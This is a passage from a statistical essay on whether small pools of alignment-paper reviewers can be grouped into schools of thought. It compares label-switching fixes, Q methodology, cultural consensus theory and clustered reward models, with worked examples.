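The simplest remedy is an ordering constraint, such as in every draw giving the name "cluster 1" to the cluster with the higher approval rate on a chosen item. On an uncontested item, both schools have the same approval rate, so the constraint would assign names almost at random. The constraint can also misassign names on a contested item. Suppose that two of three raters from one school approved it and one of three from the other did. With a uniform prior, the estimated rates are in the opposite order in 24% of draws, so a rater with a true membership probability of 0.95 would average about 0.73.

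Jasra and colleagues found similar distortion when they sorted the speeds of 82 galaxies into six clusters ordered by average speed. The constraint gave the second-slowest cluster an average speed of 16.46 thousand kilometres per second, while Stephens's method gave 19.01. They also point out that an ordering constraint changes the prior, which the analyst may not have intended.

Stephens's relabelling uses all the raters instead of one item:

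1. Start with the names that the sampler happened to use.
2. Average the membership probabilities of every rater over all draws.
3. In each draw, choose the naming that brings its membership probabilities (p) closest to these averages (q), measured by the sum of p × log(p/q) over all raters and clusters.
4. Recalculate the averages and repeat until no names change.

If the names in the table had swapped after draw 600 instead of 500, Rater A's average probability for cluster 1 would be 0.59. In the last 400 draws, A's probability is 0.05. Swapping the names back would make it 0.95, which is closer to 0.59, so the method would swap them. If the names had swapped exactly halfway through, the two options would tie, which is one reason to try several starting points. When applied to the crabs, the method separated the two groups again. Zhu and Fan (2018), in *Relabelling Algorithms for Large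 Dataset Mixture Models*, criticise methods of this kind as too slow for large datasets, but small pools avoid that problem because 24 raters, two clusters and 10,000 draws require storing only 480,000 probabilities.

Another approach, from *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues, 2015), is to label each cluster by one of its members. The analyst looks for one such "pivot" per cluster, chosen so that the pivots almost never share a cluster. In each draw, the cluster containing the first pivot becomes cluster 1, and so on. If two pivots fall in the same cluster, the analyst has to discard the draw. In simulations with four well-separated groups, the analyst could keep more than 99% of draws with the best rules for choosing pivots. When the groups overlapped, the share kept ranged from 8% to 51% across the seven rules.

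Discarded draws matter because they are the ones in which the grouping was in doubt. For example, two raters from opposite weak schools, each with a 0.865 probability of belonging to their own school, would land in the same cluster in 23% of draws (2 × 0.865 × 0.135). Dropping those draws makes the two raters look perfectly separated.

Maximum-overlap matching keeps every draw. The analyst picks a reference partition, then renames the clusters in each draw so that as many raters as possible keep their reference cluster. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, describes several versions, including one that updates the reference as it goes. Suppose the reference has A, B and C in cluster 1 and D, E and F in cluster 2, and a draw has C, D, E and F in cluster 1 and A and B in cluster 2. Under the draw's original names, only C matches. After the analyst swaps the names, the other five raters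 match and only C has changed clusters.

Like Hennig's best-match scores, this method overstates agreement. If two partitions each split 24 raters by coin toss, 58% of the raters would still agree on average after matching. Matching also picks one way of naming the clusters even when two fit almost equally well. *Probabilistic relabelling strategies for the label switching problem in Bayesian mixture models* (Sperrin, Jaki and Wit, 2010) instead gives each possible naming a probability, so the results reflect uncertainty about the names.

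Many questions can be answered without naming the clusters. Egidi and colleagues note that the probability that two raters share a cluster is the same however the clusters are named. Estimating it for each pair as the share of draws that put them together gives a co-membership matrix like the one from resampling, except that every draw includes all 24 raters, so a small school cannot drop out. An editor who wants reviewers from different schools can pick a pair with low co-membership. The editor needs names only to describe a school or say which one a rater belongs to.

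### Renaming and reassignment

Two draws can differ because the clusters have swapped names, which is harmless, or because raters have moved between clusters, which is evidence that the data don't determine the grouping. Grün and Leisch (2008), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models under genuine multimodality*, call a model genuinely multimodal if it has several well-supported solutions that differ by more than the names of their clusters. Most relabelling methods assume that this does not happen, and Grün and Leisch warn that these methods may fail completely when it does. The problem affects bootstrap refits as well as draws from a sampler.

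Suppose that half the draws group four raters as AB and CD, and the other half as AC and BD. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is −0.5, whereas a mere swap of names would leave it at 1. After relabelling, the analyst might report these membership probabilities for cluster 1:

| Rater | AB and CD | AC and BD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
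| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B and C are never in the same cluster, so their co-membership is zero. An editor who saw only the averages, which look like two firm members and two undecided raters, might conclude that B and C are together about half the time. Membership probabilities cover each rater separately and don't show which raters cluster together, so an analyst should publish the co-membership matrix as well.

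Grün and Leisch propose sorting the draws into distinct solutions and labelling the clusters at the same time. In the four-rater example, this would give two partitions, each with a weight of one half, which is more informative than an average of the two, provided the sampler has visited both.

### Why small pools look too certain

Reporting membership probabilities helps only if they are well calibrated, and in small pools they tend to be too close to 0 or 1. With two clusters and 60 items, the model must estimate 120 approval probabilities and one free cluster share from 360 ratings, so each approval probability rests on about three ratings. Three members of a strong school give the same verdict on an item 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and when they do, EM would estimate the approval probability as exactly 0 or 1.

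These extreme estimates can make meaningless clusters look certain. Suppose that the pool has no schools, every verdict is a coin toss, and an analyst divides the raters at random into clusters 1 and 2. Suppose also that three members of cluster 2 have judged each item that a particular rater in cluster 1 judged. On any one item, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all three gave the opposite verdict to this rater. If this happens on even one item, the model estimates that members of cluster 2 never give the rater's verdict on that item, and so rules the rater out of cluster 2. The model cannot rule the rater out of cluster 1 in this way, because that cluster's approval rates include the rater's own verdicts.

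Over 15 items, the chance of at least one such exclusion is 1 − (7/8)¹⁵ = 0.87. About 87% of raters would therefore belong to their randomly chosen cluster with an estimated probability of exactly 1. EM would change this partition little if it started there, and from a different start it would probably reach a different partition with equally extreme membership probabilities.

The entropy score, a common summary of membership probabilities, would not detect this problem. It is 1 when every membership is certain and 0 when every rater is equally likely to be in any cluster. *Disentangling food addiction–related symptom profiles in anorexia nervosa* follows the convention that a score above 0.80 shows adequate separation. The random partition would score at least 0.87 on average, because 87% of its raters have no measured uncertainty.

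Simulations support part of this explanation. *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* (Wurpts and Geiser, 2014) reports fitting latent class models to simulated samples of 100 to 2,000 people. Larger samples generally produced fewer estimates stuck at 0 or 1. More items, or items that separated the classes better, could sometimes make up for a small sample. But even the smallest sample was four times the size of the example pool. Extra items also help only if raters judge more items, because each new item adds an approval probability for every cluster.

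### Confident memberships that change on refitting

The gap between confidence and stability can be wide even in a large sample. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, analysed the answers of 4,788 Americans to eight survey questions about AI. Their mixture model let the links between answers differ between clusters, and they settled on five clusters. They then refitted the model to 20 bootstrap resamples and compared each result with the original using maximum-overlap matching.

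| Measure over 20 refits | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean probability of a respondent's most likely cluster | 0.968 |
| Mean share of respondents assigned to their original cluster | 0.726 |
| Lowest share | 0.486 |
| Highest share | 0.909 |

The refits assigned respondents to clusters with an average probability of almost 97%, but more than a quarter of the assignments differed from the original. The probability measures how clearly each person belongs to one of the fitted clusters, taking those clusters as given, while the comparison with the original also reflects changes in the clusters themselves. An agreement of 0.726 is still far better than chance, since two unrelated partitions with the original cluster sizes would agree on only about 30% of respondents.

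Rafe and Das consider the three largest clusters adequately stable and attribute the instability mainly to the two smallest, which sometimes merged with others. But those two hold only 14% of respondents. If all their members had changed cluster in every refit, and no one else had, the average agreement would still have been 0.86, so much of the movement must have involved the three larger clusters. In the worst refit, members of those three clusters who changed assignment made up at least 37% of all respondents.

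This sample has about 200 times as many people as the example pool. Its respondents answered all eight questions, whereas the pool's raters leave three-quarters of the table empty. A membership probability of 0.97 from a small pool is not very trustworthy until the analyst has refitted the model.

### Ten raters of comments on immigration

The closest recent example with a small group of raters has a very full table. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people judge whether each of 3,000 social media comments on immigration was racist. Their model found two clusters, with six and four raters. It is a relative of the latent class model that gives each comment a severity score instead of giving each cluster a separate probability for every comment:

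P(rater j labels comment i racist) = Φ(λⱼθᵢ − γⱼ)

Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability. θᵢ is how severe the rater's cluster considers the comment, λⱼ is how closely the rater's labels follow that severity, and γⱼ is how severe a comment must seem before the rater calls it racist.

The last term separates strictness from viewpoint, which a plain latent class model cannot do. Two raters in the larger cluster had thresholds of 2.03 and −0.09. Under the formula, their chances of labelling a comment of average severity racist are 2% and 54% respectively, yet they ranked comments similarly enough to share a cluster. A plain latent class model might have grouped raters by how often they use the label. It could also group alignment reviewers this way, since some approve far more work than others.

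Cucco and colleagues assigned each rater to a single cluster. The two clusters' severity scores had a correlation of 0.60, so the viewpoints overlapped considerably. The paper reported narrow ranges for the raters' thresholds and other parameters, but no membership probabilities, co-membership matrix or stability check, so readers cannot tell whether any rater was close to the border between clusters. With 3,000 labels per rater, the assignments may well be secure for these ten people, but that would not show that another ten would divide in the same way.

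Some mixture models need few ratings from each person because they can combine the labels of many similar people. Mena, Ñanculef and Valle (2020) grouped annotators who shared a pattern of labelling, and found advantages over other methods when there were many annotators with few labels each. The example pool also has few ratings per person, but each school has only 12 people whose ratings can be combined.

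### How much the prior decides

Critics object that with so few ratings, the prior strongly influences the results. Even a uniform prior, which treats every approval probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, acts like one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection for each cluster and item. With two clusters and 60 items, that adds 240 imaginary ratings to the 360 real ones.

The effect on individual raters can be large. Suppose that on each of four items, three members of cluster 1 approved and three members of cluster 2 rejected. A new rater approves three of these items and rejects the fourth. If the clusters are of equal size, the answer depends on the prior as follows:

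| Imaginary ratings per cluster and item | Estimated approval rate in cluster 1 | New rater's probability of being in cluster 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| 2 (uniform prior) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

With no imaginary ratings, the model cannot place the rater in either cluster, because the mixed verdicts have zero probability in both. Some prior is therefore useful, and it need not be vague. *Bayesian Identification and Estimation of Growth Mixture Models* (Xiao, Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal, 2025) found that with vague priors a sampler could get stuck with an almost empty cluster, and that more informative priors reduced the problem.

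The prior that Xiao and colleagues placed on the cluster shares would have a much stronger effect in a small pool. In their analysis of 405 children in three clusters, it acted roughly like adding ten children of known membership to each cluster, or 30 in total. With two clusters, the same prior would add the equivalent of 20 raters to a pool of 24, pulling the estimated shares strongly towards equality. If the pool really had a cluster of only three raters, this prior would make it harder to find.

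Supporters reply that every clustering method relies on assumptions, and a prior at least makes them explicit. K-means, for example, favours compact clusters of similar width, but its users rarely mention this. An analyst can also change the prior and run the model again, as *Identifying dietary consumption patterns from survey data* recommends. If two raters have a co-membership probability above 0.9 under every reasonable prior, an editor can treat them as members of the same cluster. If the probability ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 depending on the prior, the ratings are not enough to determine whether the two belong together.

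This reply works only if the analyst publishes the alternatives. Rafe and Das did, and their first-stage model found three clusters instead of five when they used a prior that favoured fewer. The choice of prior mattered even with 4,788 respondents, and it would matter far more with 24 raters.

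## The view that a few people are enough to define a viewpoint

A mixture model estimates what share of raters belongs to each cluster, and 24 people are too few for a reliable estimate. Researchers who use Q methodology instead ask which viewpoints exist on a topic and what each one consists of, and leave the question of how common they are to large surveys. William Stephenson, a psychologist and physicist, introduced the method in 1935. Brown (1993), in *A Primer on Q Methodology*, notes that even Q studies of public opinion rarely use more than 50 people.

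Q researchers choose participants for diversity instead of drawing them at random. If 5% of alignment experts share a viewpoint, a random pool of 24 would include two or more of them only 34% of the time, so a Q researcher would seek them out. The proportions in the resulting pool don't show how common each viewpoint is among experts, but an editor who wants one reviewer from each school doesn't need to know that. The approach still depends on whom the researcher can reach. McLean also aimed for a range of opinions and still had nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

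### From rankings to viewpoints

A Q study usually runs as follows.

1. Collect opinions on the topic from interviews, articles and debates, and choose statements that cover their range, usually 40 to 80.
2. Ask each person to sort all the statements on a grid that runs from "most disagree" to "most agree", with a fixed number of places at each level.
3. Correlate every person's ranking with every other person's.
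4. Extract factors from these correlations. A factor is an idealised ranking that resembles those of a group of people. A person's loading is the correlation between their ranking and the factor.
5. Rotate the factors, so that most people have a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the others.
6. Flag the people who clearly represent each factor.
7. Average the flagged people's rankings to get the ranking that defines the viewpoint, and interpret it, ideally with the help of interviews.

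Because everyone fills the same grid, and its scores average zero, the correlation in step 3 has a simple form:

r = 1 − ΣD² / (ΣA² + ΣB²)

The correlation between two rankings is 1 − ΣD²/(ΣA² + ΣB²), where A and B are the scores that two people gave to a statement and D is the difference between them. Brown's example has ten rankings of 20 statements about Q methodology, each scored from −3 to +3. Brown made all ten, one to express a personal view and nine to imitate other people or schools of thought. The squared scores in each ranking add up to 66. The squared differences between Brown's own ranking and that of a "Professor Follet" add up to 220, so their correlation is 1 − 220/(66 + 66) = −0.67, a strong disagreement.

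Rotation moves the axes without changing where people are. Before rotation, "Professor Martin" had loadings of 0.15 and 0.78 on the two main factors, and the textbook author Fred Kerlinger had 0.50 and 0.47. After Brown turned the axes by about 70 degrees, Martin had 0.79 and 0.13 and Kerlinger had 0.62 and −0.31, so both belonged mainly to the same factor. The finished analysis had two factors, one with people at both ends, which made three viewpoints, represented by five, three and two rankings.

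Brown looked for that rotation because Martin had cited Kerlinger with approval. Akhtar-Danesh (2016), in *An Overview of the Statistical Techniques in Q Methodology*, objects that an analyst who rotates by hand can continue until a convincing result appears, and that another analyst might not reproduce it. In the 1993 primer, Brown noted that automatic rotation would have given nearly the same result in this example, but that rotation guided by theory often leads to quite different results. A journal would do better to use automatic rotation, since an editor who already believes in two schools could otherwise rotate the factors by hand until those schools appear.

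For step 6, Zabala, in *qmethod*, a description of software for Q analysis, gives two rules. With N statements, the program flags a person for a factor if

- the person's loading is larger than 1.96/√N, ignoring its sign, and
- the square of that loading is larger than the sum of the squares of the person's other loadings.

The minimum loading is 0.44 with 20 statements and 0.34 with 33. Step 7 gives more weight to people with higher loadings. Brown's weight is the loading divided by one minus the square of the loading, so a loading of 0.93 has a weight of 6.88 and a loading of 0.72 has a weight of 1.50.

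### Two or three people per factor

According to Akhtar-Danesh, Q researchers commonly keep any factor with at least two or three flagged people. Brown's example does the same, with the viewpoint of Martin and Kerlinger resting on two rankings. Brown argues that additional participants would have "virtually no impact" on the ranking that defines a factor, but this depends on how closely they resemble the people already there. A third person with a loading of 0.80 would carry 23% of the weight in the Martin and Kerlinger viewpoint, enough to move any statement on which that person disagreed with the other two.

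Statisticians outside the Q tradition often keep a factor only if its eigenvalue, the sum of everyone's squared loadings on it, is above 1. *The Importance of Factors in Q Methodology* (Brown, 1978) shows how this rule can discard an important viewpoint. Thirteen staff members on a psychiatric ward each sorted 50 statements, and one of the four resulting factors represented only the physician in charge. Its eigenvalue was 0.97, so the rule would have dropped it, although the physician made the final decisions and disagreed sharply with the psychologists about secrecy and hierarchy. An eigenvalue is a poor guide to a viewpoint's importance because it depends on how many like-minded people the researcher happened to invite.

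This argument justifies keeping a small factor that is real. It doesn't show that a small factor is real, and Q researchers' usual measure of reliability is generous on that point. For a factor with p flagged people it is

reliability = 0.8p / (1 + 0.8(p − 1))

This estimates how well the factor's ranking would correlate with one from another p people who hold the same viewpoint. Two people give 0.89 and three give 0.92. But 0.8 is the customary correlation between two rankings by the same person, so the formula treats two people who share a viewpoint as if they were one person answering twice. In the example pool, two members of a strong school agree on 68% of items, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. For a weak school it is about 0.09. Putting those values in place of 0.8 gives much lower reliabilities, even if every rater judges every item:

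| People in the factor | Standard formula | Strong school | Weak school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

A strong school would need about 14 members to reach the reliability that the standard formula gives to two.

Chance can also produce factors that pass the flagging rules. If 24 people ranked 33 statements at random, a rough calculation suggests that the largest factor would have an eigenvalue of about 3, because the analysis extracts the best-fitting pattern. About eight of the 24 people would exceed the minimum loading of 0.34. If the analyst extracted three factors, about six people would pass both rules, at least twice as many as the usual practice requires.

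An analyst can compare each factor with factors from random rankings, but this test would reject the physician's factor along with the noise. When only one or two people hold a viewpoint, asking them to sort the statements again some weeks later is more useful. Someone who sorted at random will produce an unrelated ranking, while someone with a settled view should roughly repeat the first. Repeating the sort can show that one expert holds a distinct view, but only other people's rankings can show that they share it.

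### Resampling nine respondents

Zabala and Pascual (2016), in *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives*, analyzed a well-known dataset in which nine people ranked 33 statements about values and democracy. They extracted three factors, each with three flagged people, and repeated the whole analysis on 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the nine people.

They first had to solve a version of the label-switching problem. Two factors of similar size can change places between resamples, and any factor can reverse its signs, so that agreement looks like disagreement. Their correction for each resample was:

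1. List the original loadings of the people in the resample, in the same order and with the same repeats.
2. Correlate these with the new loadings, factor by factor.
3. If a new factor correlates better with a different original factor, move it to that position.
4. If a new factor correlates negatively with its original, reverse its signs.

Seven of the nine people were stable. The analysis flagged them for their original factor in 83% to 98% of the resamples that contained them. It flagged the other two, US8 and FR9, in only 72% and 59%, and US8 moved to a different factor in 22% of resamples. Both had passed the flagging rules in the original analysis, US8 with a loading of 0.66 and FR9 with −0.45, so a standard report would have presented them as clear representatives.

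The viewpoints changed less than these two memberships. Each of the three defining rankings has 33 statements. When Zabala and Pascual averaged over the resamples, 22 of the 99 positions changed, all by one place, and 14 of those changes were in the factor that included FR9. An analyst could therefore describe the other two viewpoints with some confidence while leaving FR9 unassigned.

The flagging percentages are weaker evidence that anyone shares a viewpoint. The analysis flagged US2 for the same factor in 98% of resamples. Among the resamples that contained US2, about 12% included neither of the factor's other two members, so the analysis flagged US2 without them in at least 10%. Sometimes US2's own copies helped, because a rater drawn twice supplies two identical rankings, which is enough to meet a two-person minimum.

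In Zabala and Pascual's simulations, the bootstrap estimated the spread of results very accurately with 45 respondents or more. Their own example and a pool of 24 are both far below that number. With so few people, the error bars around a viewpoint are themselves uncertain. Fairweather, whose work they cite, found that interpretations could change remarkably between subsamples when few people clearly represented a factor.

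### Inferring shared answers from a few informants

Anthropologists have a more exact account of how many people they need. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, asked how a researcher can learn a community's beliefs without knowing the right answers or which informants know them. Their cultural consensus theory makes three assumptions:

- One set of correct answers applies to all informants.
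- Informants answer independently, so they agree only because each of them knows some of those answers.
- Each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

That chance is the informant's competence, D. An informant who doesn't know an answer guesses. On true-or-false questions, informants i and j therefore agree with probability

P(agree) = (1 + DᵢDⱼ) / 2

Doubling two informants' observed agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives an estimate of DᵢDⱼ, the product of their competences. Three informants form three pairs, and the three products are enough to estimate each person's competence. Suppose that A and B agree on 86% of questions, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 70%. The products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, so A's competence is √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = 0.9. B's is then 0.8 and C's is 0.5.

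Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer from the raters' competences and replies. Each reply multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by (1 + D)/(1 − D), which is 19 for A, 9 for B and 3 for C. If A answers "true" and the other two answer "false", the odds are 27 to 19 in favour of "false", a probability of only 59%.

Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The competences inferred from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' scores. The method found the right answer to every question but one, which most of the students got wrong. With only four students, two good and two poor, it got 37 of the 40 right.

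They also calculated how many informants a researcher needs if all have about the same competence:

| Average competence | To settle 95% of questions with 95% confidence | To settle 95% with 99% confidence | To settle 99% with 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 23 | Well over 30 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 9 | 16 |

The example pool fits this scheme if each school's verdicts count as its correct answers. A member of a strong school follows its verdicts 80% of the time, which means a competence of 0.6. At that level, a school needs 11 members to settle 95% of items with 95% confidence, and each strong school has 12. A member of a weak school has a competence of 0.3, which is below the table's range. Romney and colleagues doubt that their model applies when the average correlation between informants is much below 0.3, and the average in a weak school is 0.09.

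These numbers assume that everyone rates every item, but in the example pool each item has only about three ratings from each school. Even if the analyst knew who belonged to each strong school, a majority of three members would match the school's verdict 90% of the time, compared with 99% for a majority of all 12 members. All three would agree, and so give more than 95% confidence, on only about half of the items.

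The independence of ratings is also doubtful in a small field, where experts may know each other's opinion of a paper before they rate it. Three independent approvals from raters in a strong school give odds of 64 to 1 that the school approves. If two of the raters copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1.

According to *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013), the model can assign substantially different competence scores to equally competent informants. An editor should test whether the differences exceed what chance would produce before using such scores to rank reviewers.

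### Testing for a single culture

Consensus theory can find a viewpoint's content from so few people because it assumes that they share the same viewpoint. Romney and colleagues check this assumption with a factor analysis of the agreement between informants. If there is one culture, everyone should load positively on the largest factor, which should be several times the size of the next.

Two studies in Guatemala, with pools about as large as the example pool, illustrate the check. In one, 24 informants classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. The largest factor explained 69% of the variance and the next explained 8%. The average competence was 0.82, and the model could classify every disease with near certainty. In the other, 23 informants classified the same diseases by whether they need "hot" or "cold" remedies. The two largest factors explained 23% and 20% of the variance, and 11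 informants had negative loadings on the larger one.

Romney and colleagues repeated the check on the 12 people with positive loadings, whom an analyst looking for clusters might have reported as one of two schools of thought about remedies. In this group, the two largest factors explained 24% and 22%, so this half of the pool didn't share a set of beliefs either.

The same check would help with alignment raters. If all 24 members of the example pool judged all 60 items, the pool would fail the check because the two schools would produce two factors of similar size. Each strong school would pass on its own, with its first factor about four times as large as its second. A weak school would probably fail because its first factor would be only slightly larger than those produced by noise.

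Later models estimate several sets of answers at once. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) builds on a model by Anders and colleagues that allows multiple "consensus truths". This brings consensus theory close to the latent class model. The analyst must again infer who belongs to which group, so the theory loses the advantage that made small samples sufficient.

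*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) reports good results from sparse data with a model that also uses embeddings, which are numerical summaries that a neural network produces for each item. Raters' verdicts on one paper can then inform estimates for similar papers. For alignment research, this would help only if the embeddings captured what the schools disagree about. Two papers on the same topic may have similar embeddings even though one school accepts the method of only one of them.

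### Empty cells and a common core

Q methodology can't use the example pool's ratings as they stand, because it needs every person to rank every statement. By Brown's rule of thumb, a correlation between two people should be at least 2 to 2.5 times its standard error, which is about 1/√N, where N is the number of items both have rated. Two raters in the pool share 3.75 items on average, so the standard error is 0.52 and the correlation would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

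Having all 24 raters judge all 40 papers would fill the table, but it would take 960 reviews and cost $480,000 to $1.92 million at the Alignment Journal's planned fees. A cheaper option is to have every rater judge the same smaller set of papers. The pool's 360 ratings would cover 15 papers judged by all 24 raters, which is four times the present overlap but far fewer items than a Q study normally uses. Asking raters to rank these papers would also remove differences in strictness, since harsh and lenient reviewers must fill the same grid.

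Alternatively, the raters could sort short statements about what makes alignment research good, which takes much less work than reviewing papers. Field's survey had only nine statements, too few for this, but interviews such as McLean's could supply more. The researcher would then have to check whether people with different viewpoints also judge the same papers differently, because otherwise an editor would gain nothing by choosing a reviewer from each viewpoint.

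## The view that clusters need only improve predictions

Machine-learning developers often set aside whether a viewpoint really exists and consider a cluster justified if it predicts held-out ratings (those kept back from the model) better than two alternatives. One is a single average for everyone, which ignores real differences between raters. The other is a separate model for each rater, which has very little data to learn from.

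A cluster can improve predictions without being a school of thought. In the earlier example of opinion spread evenly from 1 to 5, predicting 3 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1.33. Splitting the raters into two clusters at the midpoint, and predicting 2 for the lower cluster and 4 for the upper, reduces the error to 0.33 even though no gap separates the clusters.

How much clusters help depends on how far apart the schools are. Suppose that three members of each school in the example pool have judged a paper, and an analyst predicts the verdict of a seventh rater by majority vote, breaking ties at random. Averaged over contested and uncontested items, the share of correct predictions is:

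| Whose majority the analyst uses | Strong schools | Weak schools |
|---|---|---|
| All six raters | 63.3% | 54.0% |
| The three from the seventh rater's school | 73.8% | 56.5% |
| Three from the same estimated cluster | 72.1% | 54.4% |
| Three of the six at random | 61.9% | 53.3% |

The third row assumes that one of the 24 raters is in the wrong cluster if the schools are strong and five if they are weak, as in the earlier calculation. With strong schools, predictions still improve by about nine points despite these mistakes. With weak schools, the gain is already small, and the mistakes cancel almost all of it.

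### How clustered reward models work

Majority votes can predict verdicts only on papers that other raters have already judged. A reward model can also score new items. It is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an item as input and estimates how much a person would like it. AI developers use such scores to train chatbots and other systems. The raters typically compare two outputs, and the model turns its scores (r) into a probability:

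P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that the rater will choose A 73% of the time. A developer can train one reward model per cluster.

1. Start with K different reward models.
2. For each rater, multiply the probabilities that a model gives to the rater's actual choices. Assign the rater to the model with the highest product.
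3. Retrain each model on the choices of its assigned raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

This method is k-means with reward models in place of cluster centres. Suppose one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The products are 0.336 and 0.294, so the method assigns all three choices to the first model, although the odds in its favour are only 8 to 7.

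Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used this loop to protect minorities. They first trained a single reward model on two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, which is worse than chance for the minority. They then ran the clustering loop on 60 users simulated by the language model GPT-4, which followed written preferences. After four rounds every user was in the right cluster. The task was easy, because K was set to the true number of groups (two) and each group had 30 members with the same instructions.

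Later work has used smaller pools. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulated 30 users who labelled short clips of a moving robot as good or bad, with 50 or 100 labels per user. They let the company deploying the robot choose K, the number of clusters, because each cluster gets its own control program, which needs safety checks. They tried two, three and five clusters on the same users. Three and five clusters consistently gave users more of what they wanted than a single pooled model or a separate model for each user. The predictive view does not require deciding which of these is the true number of clusters.

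Results from real people are weaker. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) took 21 people who had compared text summaries and split them into two groups. They did not test other numbers of groups. The two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, against 52.1% for one model trained on everyone, and all three accuracies are close to guessing. The paper does not report the single model's accuracy on each group separately, so one group may simply have been easier to predict.

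More clusters can also make predictions worse. *L2CU* (2026) describes a system that groups image annotators into profiles and chooses the number of profiles, K, by silhouette score. On one dataset, accuracy rose when K went from one to two, then fell at higher values, probably because each profile was based on fewer people.

### Clusters based on agreement

The broadest test of clustering for prediction covers 40 datasets in 18 languages. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped people who had labelled texts for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. They measured the similarity of two annotators on the texts that both had labelled, using Cohen's kappa when each text had one label:

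kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For texts with several labels, they measured similarity with the Jaccard index. They subtracted each similarity from 1 to get a distance and ran k-means on the distances. In the example pool, two members of a strong school have an expected kappa of 0.36. But two raters share only about four items, and changing one verdict out of four moves kappa by 0.5.

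Belay and colleagues set K to the fewest annotations that any text has, usually three, so that every text appears in at least one cluster, but this is true for any K. The rule depends on how the organisers distributed the work, not on what the annotators think. If every item in the example pool had six ratings, the rule would give six clusters even though there are only two schools, and each cluster would average one rating per item. Because items in the pool are assigned at random, the least-rated item probably has only one or two ratings, and K would be one or two.

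Clustering took place in only 15 of the 40 datasets. In the rest, the number of annotators equalled the number of annotations per text, so each annotator counted as a cluster. The 15 datasets had between 4 and 82 annotators. Their average macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare and common labels equal weight, was:

| How the models were combined | One per annotator | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|
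| Separate models that vote | 51.8 | 61.4 |
| One model with several outputs | 54.9 | 65.0 |
| Shared text encoder with separate output layers | 57.2 | 64.1 |

A model trained on majority labels averaged 52.7, so clusters beat both alternatives by a wide margin. But in the last row of the table, three sentiment datasets account for 86 of the 103 points gained across all 15 datasets, and the median gain is two points. On the Nigerian Pidgin dataset, a model that labelled every post "negative" would score about 24. The version with one output layer per annotator scored 25.1, so it had barely learned the task. Clusters raised the score to 62.5, but that may show only that they made training easier.

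The scoring also does not match the predictive argument. Belay and colleagues combined the cluster models' outputs by majority vote and compared the result with the majority label, which measures how well the clusters recover the consensus but not how well they predict the raters who disagree with it.

### Finding groups and using groups

Prediction can also come before clustering. In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) trained neural networks to predict how each of 784 people would judge possible bias in news sentences, and how each of 398 people would respond to sentences about global warming. The networks received the text and an annotator ID but no personal details. Vitsakis and colleagues then clustered the networks' internal representations, each of which describes one person's response to one text.

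They chose the K with the highest silhouette. On the news data, nine of 18 combinations of network and method gave 19 clusters and none gave more, which suggests that 19 was the largest K they tried. One of the best combinations had a silhouette of 0.53. In seven of its 19 clusters, the political mix differed from that of the whole dataset by at least ten percentage points. These clusters may well reflect real viewpoints, but the networks made their predictions before the clustering, so the study doesn't show that clusters improve predictions.

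Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, used known groups, such as men and women, rather than trying to discover groups. Their model resembles cultural consensus theory with a separate answer key for each group, and it estimates how often each annotator answers carelessly.

Ivey and colleagues tested the model on 150 simulated annotators whose two groups held different opinions on 20% of items. Annotators answered at random 10% of the time. With five annotations per item, the model recovered the smaller group's opinion with the following accuracy:

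| Smaller group's share of annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 30% | 92% |
| 50% | 98% |

The groups agreed on 80% of items, so using the larger group's true labels for the smaller group would have been right 80% of the time. For a group of 15 people (10%), that would have been better than modelling the group separately. The simulated annotators were also more consistent than the raters in the example pool. They answered at random at most 25% of the time in any simulation, while members of a strong school behave as if they do so 40% of the time, and members of a weak school 70%.

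On real data, Ivey and colleagues tested whether models trained on NUTMEG's labels could predict the ratings of people outside the training data. For politeness, NUTMEG beat the alternatives when the researchers grouped people by age, education or gender, but not by race. For offensiveness, it made no significant difference. A grouping can therefore improve predictions for one kind of judgement but not another.

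### Random clusters as a control

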